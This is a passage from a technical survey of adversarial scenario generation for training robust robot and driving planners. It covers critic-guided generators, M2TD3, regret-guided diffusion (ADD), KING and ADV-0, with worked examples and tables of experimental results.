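$$\frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\omega} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega} + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial s_t}\right)\frac{ds_t}{d\omega}.$$

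Most simulators compute f but not its partial derivatives. Some newer ones provide them, but the term in brackets multiplies the result at every step, so the product tends to explode or vanish over a long episode (Koning, 2024, *Gradient based adversarial domain randomization*).

Even an exact derivative of the planner's return can give the generator no direction for changing the scenario. In the driving game, the return of a planner at 10 m/s jumps from −1 to 0.5 at its stopping distance of 11.25 m. The return is flat on both sides of the jump, so its derivative there is zero.

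### From the critic to the generator's weights

A critic gets around this problem if it takes the scenario as an input. Let Q(s, a, ω) be the return that the planner can expect in scenario ω if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy μ_θ from then on. At the start of an episode, this is the quantity the generator wants to lower:

$$J(\theta,\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\,[\,Q(s_0,\mu_\theta(s_0),\omega)\,].$$

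A neural network Q_φ can learn this function from recorded episodes without differentiating the simulator. The network is differentiable in all its inputs, including ω.

Suppose that the generator turns random noise z into a scenario, ω = G(z; ψ). The chain rule then links the critic's output to the generator's weights:

$$\nabla_\psi J \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{z,s}\left[\left(\frac{\partial G(z;\psi)}{\partial \psi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\omega Q_\phi(s,\mu_\theta(s),\omega)\Big|_{\omega = G(z;\psi)}\right].$$

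The gradient on the right gives the effect of each scenario parameter on the predicted return, and the matrix on the left gives the effect of each generator weight on each scenario parameter. Backpropagation computes their product in one pass, as it does when it carries a gradient from a GAN's discriminator to its generator. The formula holds only if ω does not also change the state s. If the scenario sets the other car's starting position, and the planner can see that car, the gradient needs another term for the effect through s.

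The sign is only approximate because Q_φ is an estimate and practical methods average over stored states from many episodes, not just starting states. The generator will also exploit any errors in the critic.

To train the critic, one compares its prediction at one step with a slightly better-informed prediction made one step later. For a recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, this temporal-difference target is

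$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-h)\,Q_{\phi'}(s',\mu_\theta(s'),\omega),$$

where h is 1 if the episode ended at that step and 0 otherwise, and φ′ is a copy of the critic's weights that changes slowly, to keep the target steady. The same ω appears in the prediction and in the target, because the scenario stays fixed throughout the episode. Each stored step therefore has to carry a record of its scenario. This also makes old data reusable. A step recorded in a scenario that the generator has since abandoned still teaches the critic about that scenario.

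One full training iteration looks like this:

```
1. PLAY
   draw noise z and set ω = G(z; ψ)      (sometimes draw ω at random instead)
   run an episode in scenario ω with actions μ_θ(s) + exploration noise
   store (s, a, r, s', h, ω) for every step

2. UPDATE THE CRITIC
   draw M stored steps at random
   y_i = r_i + γ (1 − h_i) Q_φ'(s'_i, μ_θ(s'_i), ω_i)
   φ ← φ − λ_φ ∇_φ  mean_i ( y_i − Q_φ(s_i, a_i, ω_i) )²

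3. UPDATE THE PLANNER
   draw fresh noise z_i for each stored state s_i
   θ_new = θ + λ_θ ∇_θ  mean_i Q_φ( s_i, μ_θ(s_i), G(z_i; ψ) )

4. UPDATE THE GENERATOR
   ψ_new = ψ − λ_ψ ∇_ψ  mean_i Q_φ( s_i, μ_θ(s_i), G(z_i; ψ) )

5. REPLACE θ and ψ with θ_new and ψ_new, and move φ' a little towards φ
```

Steps 3 and 4 differentiate the same number, one to raise it and the other to lower it. The simulator runs only in step 1.

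### Moving the cut-in

In the driving game, suppose that the planner drives at 10 m/s and the critic has learned the following function of the cut-in distance d:

$$Q(d) = -1 + 1.5\,\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{d-11.25}{2}\right).$$

The curve rises smoothly from −1 to 0.5 and is halfway up at exactly the stopping distance.

| Cut-in distance | True return | Critic's prediction | Critic's slope per metre |
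| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.000000003 |
| 20 m | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.009 |
| 12 m | 0.5 | −0.11 | 0.18 |
| 8 m | −1 | −0.75 | 0.10 |
| 2 m | −1 | −0.99 | 0.007 |

Suppose the generator has a single parameter, the distance, and a learning rate of 10. From 12 m, its first update brings the other car 1.8 m closer, which is enough to cause a crash. From 20 m, the first update is only 9 cm, and the generator needs 25 updates to pass the stopping distance. From 50 m, the first update is about 30 nanometres, so in practice the distance stays at 50 m.

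The slope has the same sign on both sides of the crash boundary, so the generator keeps reducing the distance on the far side. Eleven updates after crossing the boundary, it proposes distances below 4.1 m, at which even a planner driving at 5 m/s would crash. The critic supplies the missing derivative, but the generator still moves toward unsolvable scenarios. Preventing this requires a different reward, such as regret, or a limit on the distance.

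The critic has a slope at 20 m only because it is slightly wrong there. Reducing the sigmoid's width from 2 m to 0.5 m would bring it closer to the true return, but its slope at 20 m would fall below one ten-millionth, and a perfect critic would have no slope there. The problem is less severe if the planner's reaction time varies from run to run, because the average return then changes gradually near the boundary. Far from the boundary, a generator that follows a single gradient can still get stuck, which is a reason to search from several starting points at once.

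### M2TD3

*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) builds this kind of search into M2TD3, a method meant for robots whose physical constants engineers know only to within a range. The scenario ω consists of one to three such constants, such as torso mass and ground friction. These constants stay fixed during an episode, and the planner can't observe them.

M2TD3 has no generator network. It applies gradient descent directly to a candidate worst case ω̂, so in the notation above ψ is simply ω̂. Tanabe and colleagues write the problem on three levels:

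$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\hat\omega}\; J(\theta,\hat\omega;\phi^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi^* \in \arg\min_{\phi} L(\phi;\theta).$$

L is the critic's average squared error against the temporal-difference target, and J is the critic's prediction for ω̂, averaged over stored states. In principle, the critic first fits the current planner, the search then finds the scenario with the lowest prediction, and the planner improves in that scenario. In practice, none of the three levels is solved fully. The critic takes one gradient step per simulator step, and the planner and ω̂ each take one every two simulator steps, all with the same learning rate.

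The stored states come from many scenarios, not only from ω̂. If ω̂ gives the robot a very heavy torso, for example, the robot might fall immediately and never reach most of these states. J is therefore not quite the planner's performance in ω̂, and the two match only if training episodes concentrate near ω̂.

M2TD3 keeps five candidate worst cases. At each update, the critic predicts the planner's return under all five. The planner then trains against the candidate with the lowest predicted return, and only that candidate is updated. Tanabe and colleagues give two reasons for keeping several candidates. A single candidate can settle in a local minimum, leaving the planner robust only to scenarios near it. And if the game has no saddle point, the planner may need to be robust to several scenarios at once. In a half-cheetah task with varying ground friction, the true worst case kept switching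 between friction values of 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 as the planner learned. The candidate chosen for training tracked these changes, moving from values near 0.1 and 4.0 early on to values around 0.5 later.

**Refreshing.** M2TD3 replaces wasted candidates with random scenarios. A candidate counts as wasted if it comes within a set distance of another candidate, or if it has been the worst in at most 5% of recent updates. This percentage is a moving average that updates faster after short episodes. A short episode usually means that the robot fell, so the scenario was probably a bad one, and the faster average quickly directs more training to it.

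The critic needs data from the whole range of scenarios to locate the worst case, but J is accurate only if the data come from near the candidates. M2TD3 samples scenarios uniformly at random for the first 100,000 steps, then samples around the candidates, favouring those that have most often been the worst. The spread around each candidate starts wide and shrinks to a tenth of its initial value by the middle of training.

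The underlying planner algorithm is TD3, a standard actor-critic method that trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions in the target. M2TD3 also adds a little noise to ω in the target so that the critic changes smoothly across scenarios.

### What the experiments showed

Tanabe and colleagues tested the method on 19 tasks with six robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and trained ten planners per method on each task. They ran every planner at ten values of each varying constant, which gave up to 1,000 combinations, with 30 episodes in each. A planner's worst-case score is its lowest average return in any combination.

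They compared M2TD3 with three methods. Random scenarios, usually called domain randomisation, draws the constants afresh for each episode. The alternating method RARL uses a critic that doesn't see the scenario. Tanabe and colleagues argue that this makes learning unstable, because returns shift for reasons that the critic can't observe, and that strict alternation between best responses can diverge even on a simple quadratic game. The third method, M3DDPG, comes from Li and colleagues, who published it in 2019 for games with several players. Its critic does see the scenario, but its target assumes that the worst scenario can take over at the next step:

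$$y = r + \gamma \min_{\omega'} Q(s',\mu_\theta(s'),\omega').$$

M3DDPG therefore prepares the planner for a robot whose mass could change at every step, which never happened in these tests.

M2TD3 had a higher mean worst-case score than RARL and M3DDPG on all 19 tasks, and a higher one than random scenarios on 13. The worst-case scores on six of the tasks were:

| Robot and what varies | M2TD3 | Random scenarios | M3DDPG | RARL |
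| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged ant, two masses | 4,130 | 1,640 | −250 | −1,770 |
| Inverted pendulum, one mass | 822 | 318 | 109 | 153 |
| Walker, friction and two masses | 1,940 | 1,320 | 280 | 0 |
| Hopper, friction and two masses | 284 | 210 | 73 | 164 |
| Half-cheetah, friction from 0.1 to 4 | 3,140 | 3,190 | −130 | −550 |
| Half-cheetah, friction from 0.1 to 3 | 5,270 | 6,760 | 1,260 | −520 |

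Random scenarios did better on three half-cheetah tasks, two humanoid stand-up tasks and one hopper task. Most of these differences are within the variation between training runs. The clear exception is the half-cheetah task with the narrower friction range, in the last row. Tanabe and colleagues designed that task, and the similar hopper task, to test small ranges. If performance hardly depends on the scenario, a planner that does well on average also does well in the worst case, and training for the average is easier. On average return, random scenarios beat M2TD3 on 13 of the 19 tasks.

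The comparison overstates M2TD3's advantage over RARL and M3DDPG, because those two ran on DDPG, the older algorithm from which TD3 was developed, while M2TD3 and random scenarios ran on TD3. Tanabe and colleagues also built a DDPG version of their own method. It still beat RARL on all 19 tasks and M3DDPG on 17, so the method itself helps. But it beat random scenarios, which still ran on TD3, on only seven, so the choice of planner algorithm mattered about as much as the choice of opponent.

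The ablation used only the inverted pendulum with a varying pole mass. The worst-case score was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. With five candidates, removing the rule that replaces rarely chosen candidates lowered the score to 541, while removing the distance rule raised it to 907. Each figure has a standard error of about 90 to 145, so the evidence that several candidates help is suggestive but not firm, and there is no evidence that the distance rule helps.

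Tanabe and colleagues also tried a softer version, SoftM2TD3, in which the planner trains on a weighted average of all five candidates instead of the worst alone. Each candidate's weight is how often it has recently been the worst. SoftM2TD3 had a higher worst-case score than M2TD3 on nine of the 19 tasks, including all three with the half-cheetah's full friction range.

### Later tests of M2TD3

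Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, repeated the comparison on five of the robots, with three varying constants each and ten runs per method. This time every method ran on TD3. They put the scores on a scale where 0 is a planner trained only on the robot's default constants and 1 is M2TD3:

| Method | Worst case, mean of five robots | Average return, mean of five robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
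| Default constants only | 0 | 0 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Random scenarios | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |

M2TD3 had the best worst-case score on every robot except the half-cheetah, where random scenarios were ahead by an insignificant margin. RARL did much better than in the 2022 experiments and beat default training in the worst case on all five robots, which suggests that DDPG had limited its earlier performance. Its average return was still lower than with no adversary. Runs varied so much that Zouitine and colleagues could draw no statistical conclusion for many of the robots. On the humanoid, M2TD3 led default training by 1 on this scale, with a spread of 3.32.

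*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* avoids using a critic that takes the scenario as input, because such a critic may generalise badly to scenarios it has little data on. Its method, IWOCS, finds bad scenarios by running the simulator and trains a separate planner for each. On average across 11 of Tanabe and colleagues' tasks, the better version of IWOCS improved on default training 2.04 times as much as M2TD3 did. Much of that average comes from two hopper tasks, with ratios of 6.5 and 4.9, and the median is 1.18. IWOCS did far worse than M2TD3 on both ant tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critic, because it reused the 2022 scores for M2TD3 and IWOCS used a different planner algorithm.

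More recent work has tried to improve the critic instead of removing it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) introduces RACER, which regularises the critic for consistency. During the first 50 to 80 training iterations, planners trained with RACER became robust to changes in mass, friction and joint damping noticeably faster than those trained with rival methods.

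### Keeping a few steps of the simulator

If a simulator does provide derivatives, a designer can use them for a short stretch and leave the rest of the episode to a critic. Koning calls this gradient-based adversarial domain randomisation. The adversary lowers

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V(s_H,\omega)$$

by following its gradient with respect to ω. The gradient of the first H rewards comes from the simulator. The critic V, which predicts the return from a state and the scenario, covers everything after that. With H = 0 the method would rely on the critic alone. With H equal to the length of the episode it would differentiate the whole simulation, and the gradients could explode. Koning used eight steps by default.

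In the experiments, the planner must swing a pendulum upright, and the pendulum's mass and length vary. Training begins with random values for both. Every five steps during an episode, the adversary changes them slightly in the direction that lowers the predicted return. The critic receives the mass and length as inputs, while the planner has to infer them from its last six observations and actions.

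Longer stretches of simulation gave more accurate predictions and let a single adversary step lower the return further. Earlier work on other systems found that gradients get worse as the stretch grows, and Koning suggests the pendulum may be too simple to show this. Giving the critic the mass and length as inputs roughly halved its prediction error during adversarial training.

Koning trained nine planners per method and tested them on a grid of 256 combinations of mass and length. Adding the adversary raised the average success rate for all three ways of drawing the initial values. The gain was largest when random sampling rarely produced the difficult combinations, where one would expect a directed search to help most. But when the initial values came from a bell curve, the versions with and without the adversary and the informed critic differed by no more than the noise. Koning also found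 the method difficult to tune and, in some configurations, much slower than using random scenarios. Without results on a more complicated robot, it is hard to know whether the simulator's gradients are worth this trouble.

### ADD: steering a diffusion model by regret

The methods so far adjust a handful of numbers. Describing a maze takes hundreds, and most combinations of values produce nothing like a useful maze. *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces ADD, which uses a critic's gradient to steer a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.

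A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples. To generate a new example, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each step, the network estimates the direction in which the noisy example would become more probable. Adding a second direction to this estimate steers the result towards a chosen property. ADD trains the diffusion model once, on ten million random mazes, and then keeps its weights fixed. It uses the critic's gradient as the second direction, changing each maze as it is generated.

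The second direction comes from an objective that rewards both regret and variety. Chung and colleagues look for the distribution of scenarios with the highest average regret plus 1/κ times its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. With u(ω) for the uniform distribution, the solution is

$$p(\omega) \propto u(\omega)\,\exp\big(\kappa\,\text{regret}(\theta,\omega)\big),$$

and the gradient of its logarithm splits into two parts:

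$$\nabla_\omega \log p(\omega) = \nabla_\omega \log u(\omega) + \kappa\,\nabla_\omega \text{regret}(\theta,\omega).$$

The diffusion model supplies the first part and a critic supplies the second, with the constant κ setting the balance between them. Against a planner at 20 m/s in the driving game, κ = 1 would give the cut-ins at 2, 8, 20 and 50 m probabilities of 10%, 35%, 45% and 10%. With κ = 5, the probability would rise to 78% for the 20 m cut-in and fall to 22% for the 8 m one and almost zero for the other two.

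The remaining difficulty is to estimate regret in a form that has a gradient. ADD's environment critic takes only the scenario as input, not a state or an action. It predicts the whole distribution of the planner's returns, as probabilities over 100 bins. The regret estimate is the average of the best returns in that distribution, up to a share α, minus the average of them all:

$$\text{regret}(\theta,\omega) \approx \text{mean of the top } \alpha \text{ of returns} - \text{mean of all returns}.$$

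In the mazes, α is 15%. If success earned 1 and failure 0, the estimate would be highest, at 0.85, for mazes that the planner solves 15% of the time, whereas learnability peaks at 50%. The estimate is zero for mazes that the planner never solves, so it doesn't steer the generator toward impossible ones. But it is also zero for solvable mazes that the planner hasn't solved yet, a weakness that ADD shares with most methods that have no second planner.

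Each round of training has three steps:

1. The diffusion model produces a batch of scenarios, steered at every stage by the critic's regret gradient.
2. The planner runs in them and updates its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. The environment critic trains on the returns. It sees each scenario with a random amount of noise added, because it has to provide gradients for half-formed mazes too.

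Chung and colleagues tested planners on 12 mazes and six walking courses that they had not trained on, with five training runs per method:

| Method | Mazes solved | Average return, two-legged walker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADD | 85% | 149.6 |
| PLR | 63% | 114.8 |
| ACCEL | 72% | 71.7 |
| ADD without regret guidance | 63% | 69.3 |
| Random scenarios | 64% | 29.5 |
| PAIRED | 59% | −2.9 |

The comparison with the unguided version is the most informative because only the critic's gradient differs. Guidance raised the maze score by 22 percentage points and more than doubled the walker's return. The comparison with PLR and ACCEL depends on whether one counts simulator steps or planner updates, since both methods use many simulator steps to score scenarios without updating the planner. When Chung and colleagues halved ADD's steps so that all three made the same number of planner updates, ADD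 only tied with ACCEL in the mazes, at 72%, but kept its lead on the walker, at 127.4. For the same number of simulator steps, ADD took about 56 hours per run in the mazes, compared with 100 for PLR and ACCEL.

The critic's gradient made mazes harder as the planner improved, adding walls and lengthening routes, but it made walking courses easier. Random courses were so difficult that planners trained with the other methods earned returns of zero or less throughout, and the critic steered the generator towards ground on which the planner could make progress. Rewarding the generator for low returns would not have encouraged this change.

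Too much guidance lowered the maze score, which stayed above 80% for κ between 5 and 20 but fell to 64% at 40 and 47% at 80, well below the score for random mazes. The quality of the diffusion model also mattered. The score was 76% when the model was trained on one million mazes instead of ten million.

After training, Chung and colleagues used the same critic to generate mazes of a chosen difficulty, by steering towards a particular return instead of towards regret. As they lowered the target return, the mazes gained walls and the goal moved further away, until at the lowest setting no path to the goal remained. This is the same behaviour as the driving game's slide towards 2 m, but in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

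Chung and colleagues do not prove a tight bound on the error of their regret estimate, nor do they prove that training converges. The critic also lags slightly behind the planner, because it learns from episodes that were run before the planner's latest changes.

### Recent driving systems

Some recent driving systems use other methods to guide the generator. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) introduces SAGE, which steers its generator by preferences instead of a critic's gradient. A single weight sets how aggressive the other traffic is. Training gradually raises this weight and separately controls how often the planner meets an adversarial scenario. SAGE uses the planner's most recent recorded drives to fit each scenario to the current planner.

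ADV-0 also keeps no data from earlier generators. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* explains that ADV-0 updates the planner once on each batch and then discards the batch, so that the data always match the current generator. M2TD3 can reuse old data because it stores the scenario with every step and its critic takes that scenario as an input. ADV-0 doesn't need such a critic, but it has to run new episodes for every update, which takes a long time when the simulator is slow.

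## Training the generator without a learned critic

A generator can also learn without a critic that takes the scenario as input. The designer can estimate the gradient from returns alone, differentiate a simplified simulator, build a differentiable copy of the planner, or rank sampled scenarios and train the generator to prefer the harder ones. These methods differ mainly in how many simulator runs they need and how closely their training signal follows the planner's real return.

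### Gradients from returns alone

The policy-gradient formula that trains the planner also works for the generator. Let g_ψ(ω) be the probability that the generator proposes scenario ω. The expected return is the average of J(θ, ω) weighted by these probabilities, and only the probabilities depend on ψ. Since ∇g = g ∇log g,

$$\nabla_\psi J(\theta,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim g_\psi}\big[(R(\omega)-b)\,\nabla_\psi \log g_\psi(\omega)\big].$$

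R(ω) is the return of one episode in scenario ω, and b is a baseline, usually the average return. The baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged but often reduces its noise. This gradient estimate is called the score-function estimate. The update makes scenarios with low returns more probable, again without differentiating the simulator, and it works for discrete choices such as where to put a wall.

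It can also handle the sudden jump in return in the driving game. Suppose the planner drives at 10 m/s and the generator draws the cut-in distance from a bell curve with a mean of 12 m and a standard deviation of 2 m. Moving the mean changes how often the planner crashes, so the average return has a slope of 0.28 per metre. But an estimate of this slope from a single episode has a standard deviation about as large as the slope itself.

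The noise gets much worse when the scenario has many parameters. A generator that sets the steering and acceleration of four cars at 80 time steps must choose 640 numbers. If only one of them affects the outcome and all have the same spread as before, the other 639 still receive random updates, because the same return multiplies every component of the gradient. The total noise rises to about 9, and averaging it down to the size of the true gradient takes roughly 1,000 episodes. A baseline barely helps, since the average return is already close to zero. A poor starting point is also a problem, because only about one episode in 160,000 would end in a crash from a mean of 20 m.

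An adversary that acts step by step, like RARL's, can credit each push with only the rewards that follow it. ADV-0 shows how much this can matter, though for the planner rather than the adversary. GRPO, one of the algorithms ADV-0 uses to train the planner, has no critic and compares several episodes from the same starting point instead. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that giving every action the return of the whole episode made training unstable, and the policy eventually collapsed, because a crash in the last second penalised all the good driving before it. ADV-0 fixed this by crediting each action with later rewards only and comparing that credit with the same time step in the other episodes. A generator that commits to a whole scenario in advance has no later steps to separate in this way.

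An adversary trained from scratch with standard reinforcement learning to produce whole traffic paths failed to converge in preliminary experiments for the same paper. Score-function gradients make most sense when the scenario has few or discrete parameters and the simulator is fast enough to run thousands of episodes per update.

### Differentiating a simplified simulator

In *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) ask whether useful gradients require a fully differentiable simulator. They replace the simulator's physics with a kinematic bicycle model, which is easy to differentiate. It computes a car's next position, heading and speed from its steering and acceleration, treating the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel.

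KING has no generator network. It directly optimises the controls of up to four other cars, which are the 640 numbers mentioned above. Each iteration simulates 20 seconds of driving, with the planner reacting to the other cars, then computes a loss and backpropagates it to the controls. The loss is the average distance between the planner's car and the closest adversary, plus penalties if adversaries hit each other or leave the road. The distance term provides a gradient even where the return is flat, so moving a car closer can lower the loss when it is still 50 m away. The loss targets only collisions, so KING does not search for scenarios in which the planner drives too slowly.

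Changing another car's steering affects the distance directly, because that car moves, and indirectly, because the planner reacts to the movement. KING's gradient includes only the direct effect, which means dropping the term ∂a_t/∂s_t from the earlier equation for ds_{t+1}/dω. The planner still reacts in every simulation, but the gradient doesn't account for how its reaction would change with the steering.

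Hanselmann and colleagues tested the method on 80 routes in the driving simulator CARLA, against a planner trained to imitate an expert. They gave each search method 180 seconds per route on one graphics processor. CMA-ES, in the table, is an evolutionary search that needs no gradients.

| Search method | Collisions found, one other car | Collisions found, four other cars | All traffic settings | Seconds per iteration |
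| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 1.38 |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 1.40 |
| KING, direct and indirect effects | 78.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% | 3.27 |
| KING, direct effect only | 86.3% | 78.8% | 82.5% | 1.90 |

The more complete gradient did worse because each iteration took 72% longer. This may not hold in a long training run. The planner tested was easy to attack, since random search succeeded on two thirds of the routes. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the indirect effect matters more once a planner becomes robust, as continued training against a generator is supposed to make it.

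Another advantage of leaving out the indirect effect is that neither the planner nor its sensors need to be differentiable. KING also caused collisions in at least 80% of scenarios for a planner that uses camera images and laser scans from CARLA. For both planners, a rule-based expert could not avoid a collision in around 20% of the scenarios.

To improve the first planner, Hanselmann and colleagues collected about 300 scenarios that the expert could solve, held out a fifth for testing, and fine-tuned the planner to imitate how the expert avoided collisions. The original planner failed all the held-out scenarios, and fine-tuning reduced its collision rate on them to 29%. Further training on ordinary traffic alone reduced the rate to only 57%, but this still means that much of the improvement didn't require adversarial data. The other cars follow fixed paths in this test, so a planner can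 avoid some collisions just by driving a little differently. The results on hand-written intersection scenarios are more convincing. The collision rate on those fell from 17.5% to 8.1% with a mixture of adversarial and ordinary data, but rose to 19.5% with ordinary data alone.

A hand-written cost function can also steer a pretrained traffic model. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) guide a diffusion model with the gradients of formulas for dangerous behaviour, such as a short time to collision. They treat the planner under test as a black box. Targeting the planner's current position tends to produce abrupt crashes that the planner can't avoid, so they target where its car will be slightly later, which leaves it time to react. They use the scenarios only for testing.

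### Differentiating from the scene to the controller

*Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (Agarwal and Chinchali, 2022) considers robots that plan from camera images and makes every component differentiable. A short numerical code v describes the scene. A renderer turns the code into an image, a perception and planning network turns the image into waypoints, and a controller computes how to follow them. The renderer is the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into codes and reconstruct the images from those codes.

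The controller uses model-predictive control. It solves an optimisation problem for the sequence of controls that follows the waypoints at the lowest cost, where cost includes both deviation and effort. Because this problem is convex, software can compute how its solution changes with the waypoints. With C for the control cost, w for the waypoints and s for the image, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dC}{dv} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial s}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial v}.$$

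The adversary replaces v with a new code v̄ that minimises

$$-C(\bar v) + \lambda\,\lVert v-\bar v\rVert^2.$$

The second term keeps the new scene close to the original. Agarwal and Chinchali measure the distance between codes because two images can differ in many pixels without differing in anything that affects the task. They train a separate small adversary for each image and keep its highest-cost scene. They then retrain the perception and planning network once on the old and new scenes together, leaving the controller unchanged.

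The new scenes also need correct waypoints. If the adversary has only changed the weather, the original waypoints still apply. If it has moved an obstacle into the robot's path, an offline planner with access to the whole scene has to supply new ones.

The tasks were two-dimensional navigation, a robot arm and an aircraft taxiing along a runway. On unfamiliar test scenes, control performance was up to 36.2% better than with standard augmentation, which alters training images at random. In the navigation task, the robot hit an obstacle in 422 of 2,200 unfamiliar scenes, compared with 489 with standard augmentation and 585 with no extra data. On ordinary scenes, standard augmentation did slightly better, with 321 collisions against 334.

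This method suits robots that already have a differentiable controller and a good image model. Its gradient reflects what matters for control more closely than KING's distance cost does, but the method can only produce scenes that the decoder can render.

### A differentiable copy of the planner

High-quality rendering makes this approach too compute-intensive for the latest camera-based driving systems. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that rendering one 5.4-second clip from six cameras takes 1.4 GPU-hours. Finding one attack takes about sixty attempts, so a search for 50 attacks with the real planner in the loop would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours, even without computing gradients through the renderer.

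Seyam and colleagues avoid rendering during the search by copying only part of the planner. A camera-based planner has a perception network, which turns images into internal features, and a planning head, which turns the features into a path. They copy the planning head, freeze its weights and place a small network, the adapter, in front of it. The adapter takes an exact map of the scene, with the positions and past movements of all road users, and outputs features that imitate those the perception network would have produced. The adapter has 0.83 million parameters, whereas the two planners they study, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, have 86.2 and 92.1 million.

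To train the adapter, they run the real planner on recorded drives and store its features c and planned path p. With b for the exact map, A for the adapter and h for the frozen head, the loss is

$$\lVert A(b)-c\rVert^2 + 0.1\,\lVert h(A(b))-p\rVert^2.$$

This construction assumes that the planner usually detects the danger but responds badly, which was the case in the tests. SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive had each detected the other car in about 96% of their collisions.

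The search for attacks is then much as in KING. A bicycle model moves one adversarial car, and gradient descent adjusts the car's controls to bring it onto the path that the copied head predicts. Here the gradient passes through the planner's own decision-making. To avoid finding the same attack repeatedly, the search fills a 5 × 5 grid of approach angles and time gaps and keeps the closest approach in each cell. Each recorded scene contributes the closest attack from its grid.

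A separate geometric solver holds the attacker's path fixed and looks for an escape path. It rejects the scene if no drivable path stays at least 4 m from the attacker after a one-second reaction delay. This check removed 15% of attacks. The search took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, and rendering the 50 chosen scenes took another 70. Seyam and colleagues then fine-tuned only the planning head on a mix of the new scenes and ordinary driving, using the escape paths as training targets.

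They tested the planners in NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic simulator in which the planner's own decisions move the car. The table gives average collision rates over three fine-tuning runs, and every alternative data set also had 50 scenes:

| Fine-tuning scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from small driving errors | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Hand-written dangerous scenes | 17.9% | 34.3% |
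| Near misses not aimed at any planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

The last two rows test transfer between planners. DiffusionDrive gained 18.3 percentage points from attacks on itself but only 6.7 from attacks on SparseDrive. SparseDrive gained 15.8 points from attacks on itself and still gained 12.3 from attacks on DiffusionDrive. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive included more head-on and braking threats. Scenes made for one planner can therefore be much less useful for another, but two planners are too few to tell when this will happen.

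Better escape paths explain only a small part of the improvement. When Seyam and colleagues added their solved escape paths to the hand-written scenes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%, still far above 19.2%. Performance in ordinary driving barely declined.

The copy predicts the planner's failures only roughly. On ordinary recorded scenes, about 60% of the collisions it predicted for SparseDrive, and 67% for DiffusionDrive, also happened with the real planner. It missed nearly half of each planner's real collisions. False alarms are the less serious error, because the planner can still learn to avoid a collision by a wider margin from a scene it survives. When the copy misses collisions, the search may never find some of the planner's weaknesses.

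Seyam and colleagues ran only one round of attack and fine-tuning, so they never retrained the generator against the improved planner. A second round looks feasible, because perception stays frozen and the same adapter could probably feed a copy of the new planning head. It would take about another 100 GPU-hours, mostly for rendering.

### Ranking sampled scenarios

ADV-0 keeps the min-max game between generator and planner but needs no gradient of the return. Its generator is a pretrained traffic model that proposes possible future paths for a car in a recorded scene. ADV-0 estimates the planner's return against each path and trains the generator to make paths with lower returns more likely.

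The target comes from a trade-off between difficulty and realism. Let g_ref be the original traffic model. The generator should minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim g_\psi}[J(\theta,\omega)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(g_\psi\,\|\,g_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the generator has moved from the original model, and the temperature β sets the price of moving. The solution is a reweighted traffic prior:

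$$p^*(\omega) \propto g_{\text{ref}}(\omega)\,\exp\big(-J(\theta,\omega)/\beta\big).$$

ADD's target has the same form, but with regret in place of negative return and a uniform distribution in place of traffic. For the driving game with a planner at 10 m/s, suppose that ordinary traffic produces the four cut-ins with the probabilities in the second column:

| Cut-in | Ordinary traffic | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
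| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m | 1% | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| 8 m | 4% | 15% | 41% | 80% |
| 20 m | 25% | 21% | 13% | almost 0% |
| 50 m | 70% | 60% | 36% | almost 0% |

The 8 m cut-in is always four times as likely as the unavoidable 2 m cut-in, because both give a return of −1 and their relative probability therefore depends only on the prior. This means the prior keeps unsolvable scenarios rare relative to other crashes only if they are rare in ordinary traffic.

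### From returns to preferences

Sampling directly from p* is difficult because its normalising constant is unknown. Preferences avoid this problem. Rearranging the formula gives

$$-J(\theta,\omega) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(\omega)}{g_{\text{ref}}(\omega)} + \text{constant},$$

and the constant cancels when one compares two paths in the same scene. The result is the same preference loss as AlignADV's, with the temperature as its β. ADV-0 favours the path with the lower return, where AlignADV favours the solvable one, and it renews the comparisons as the planner changes:

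1. After every five planner updates, the generator proposes 32 paths for another car in each of a batch of recorded scenes.
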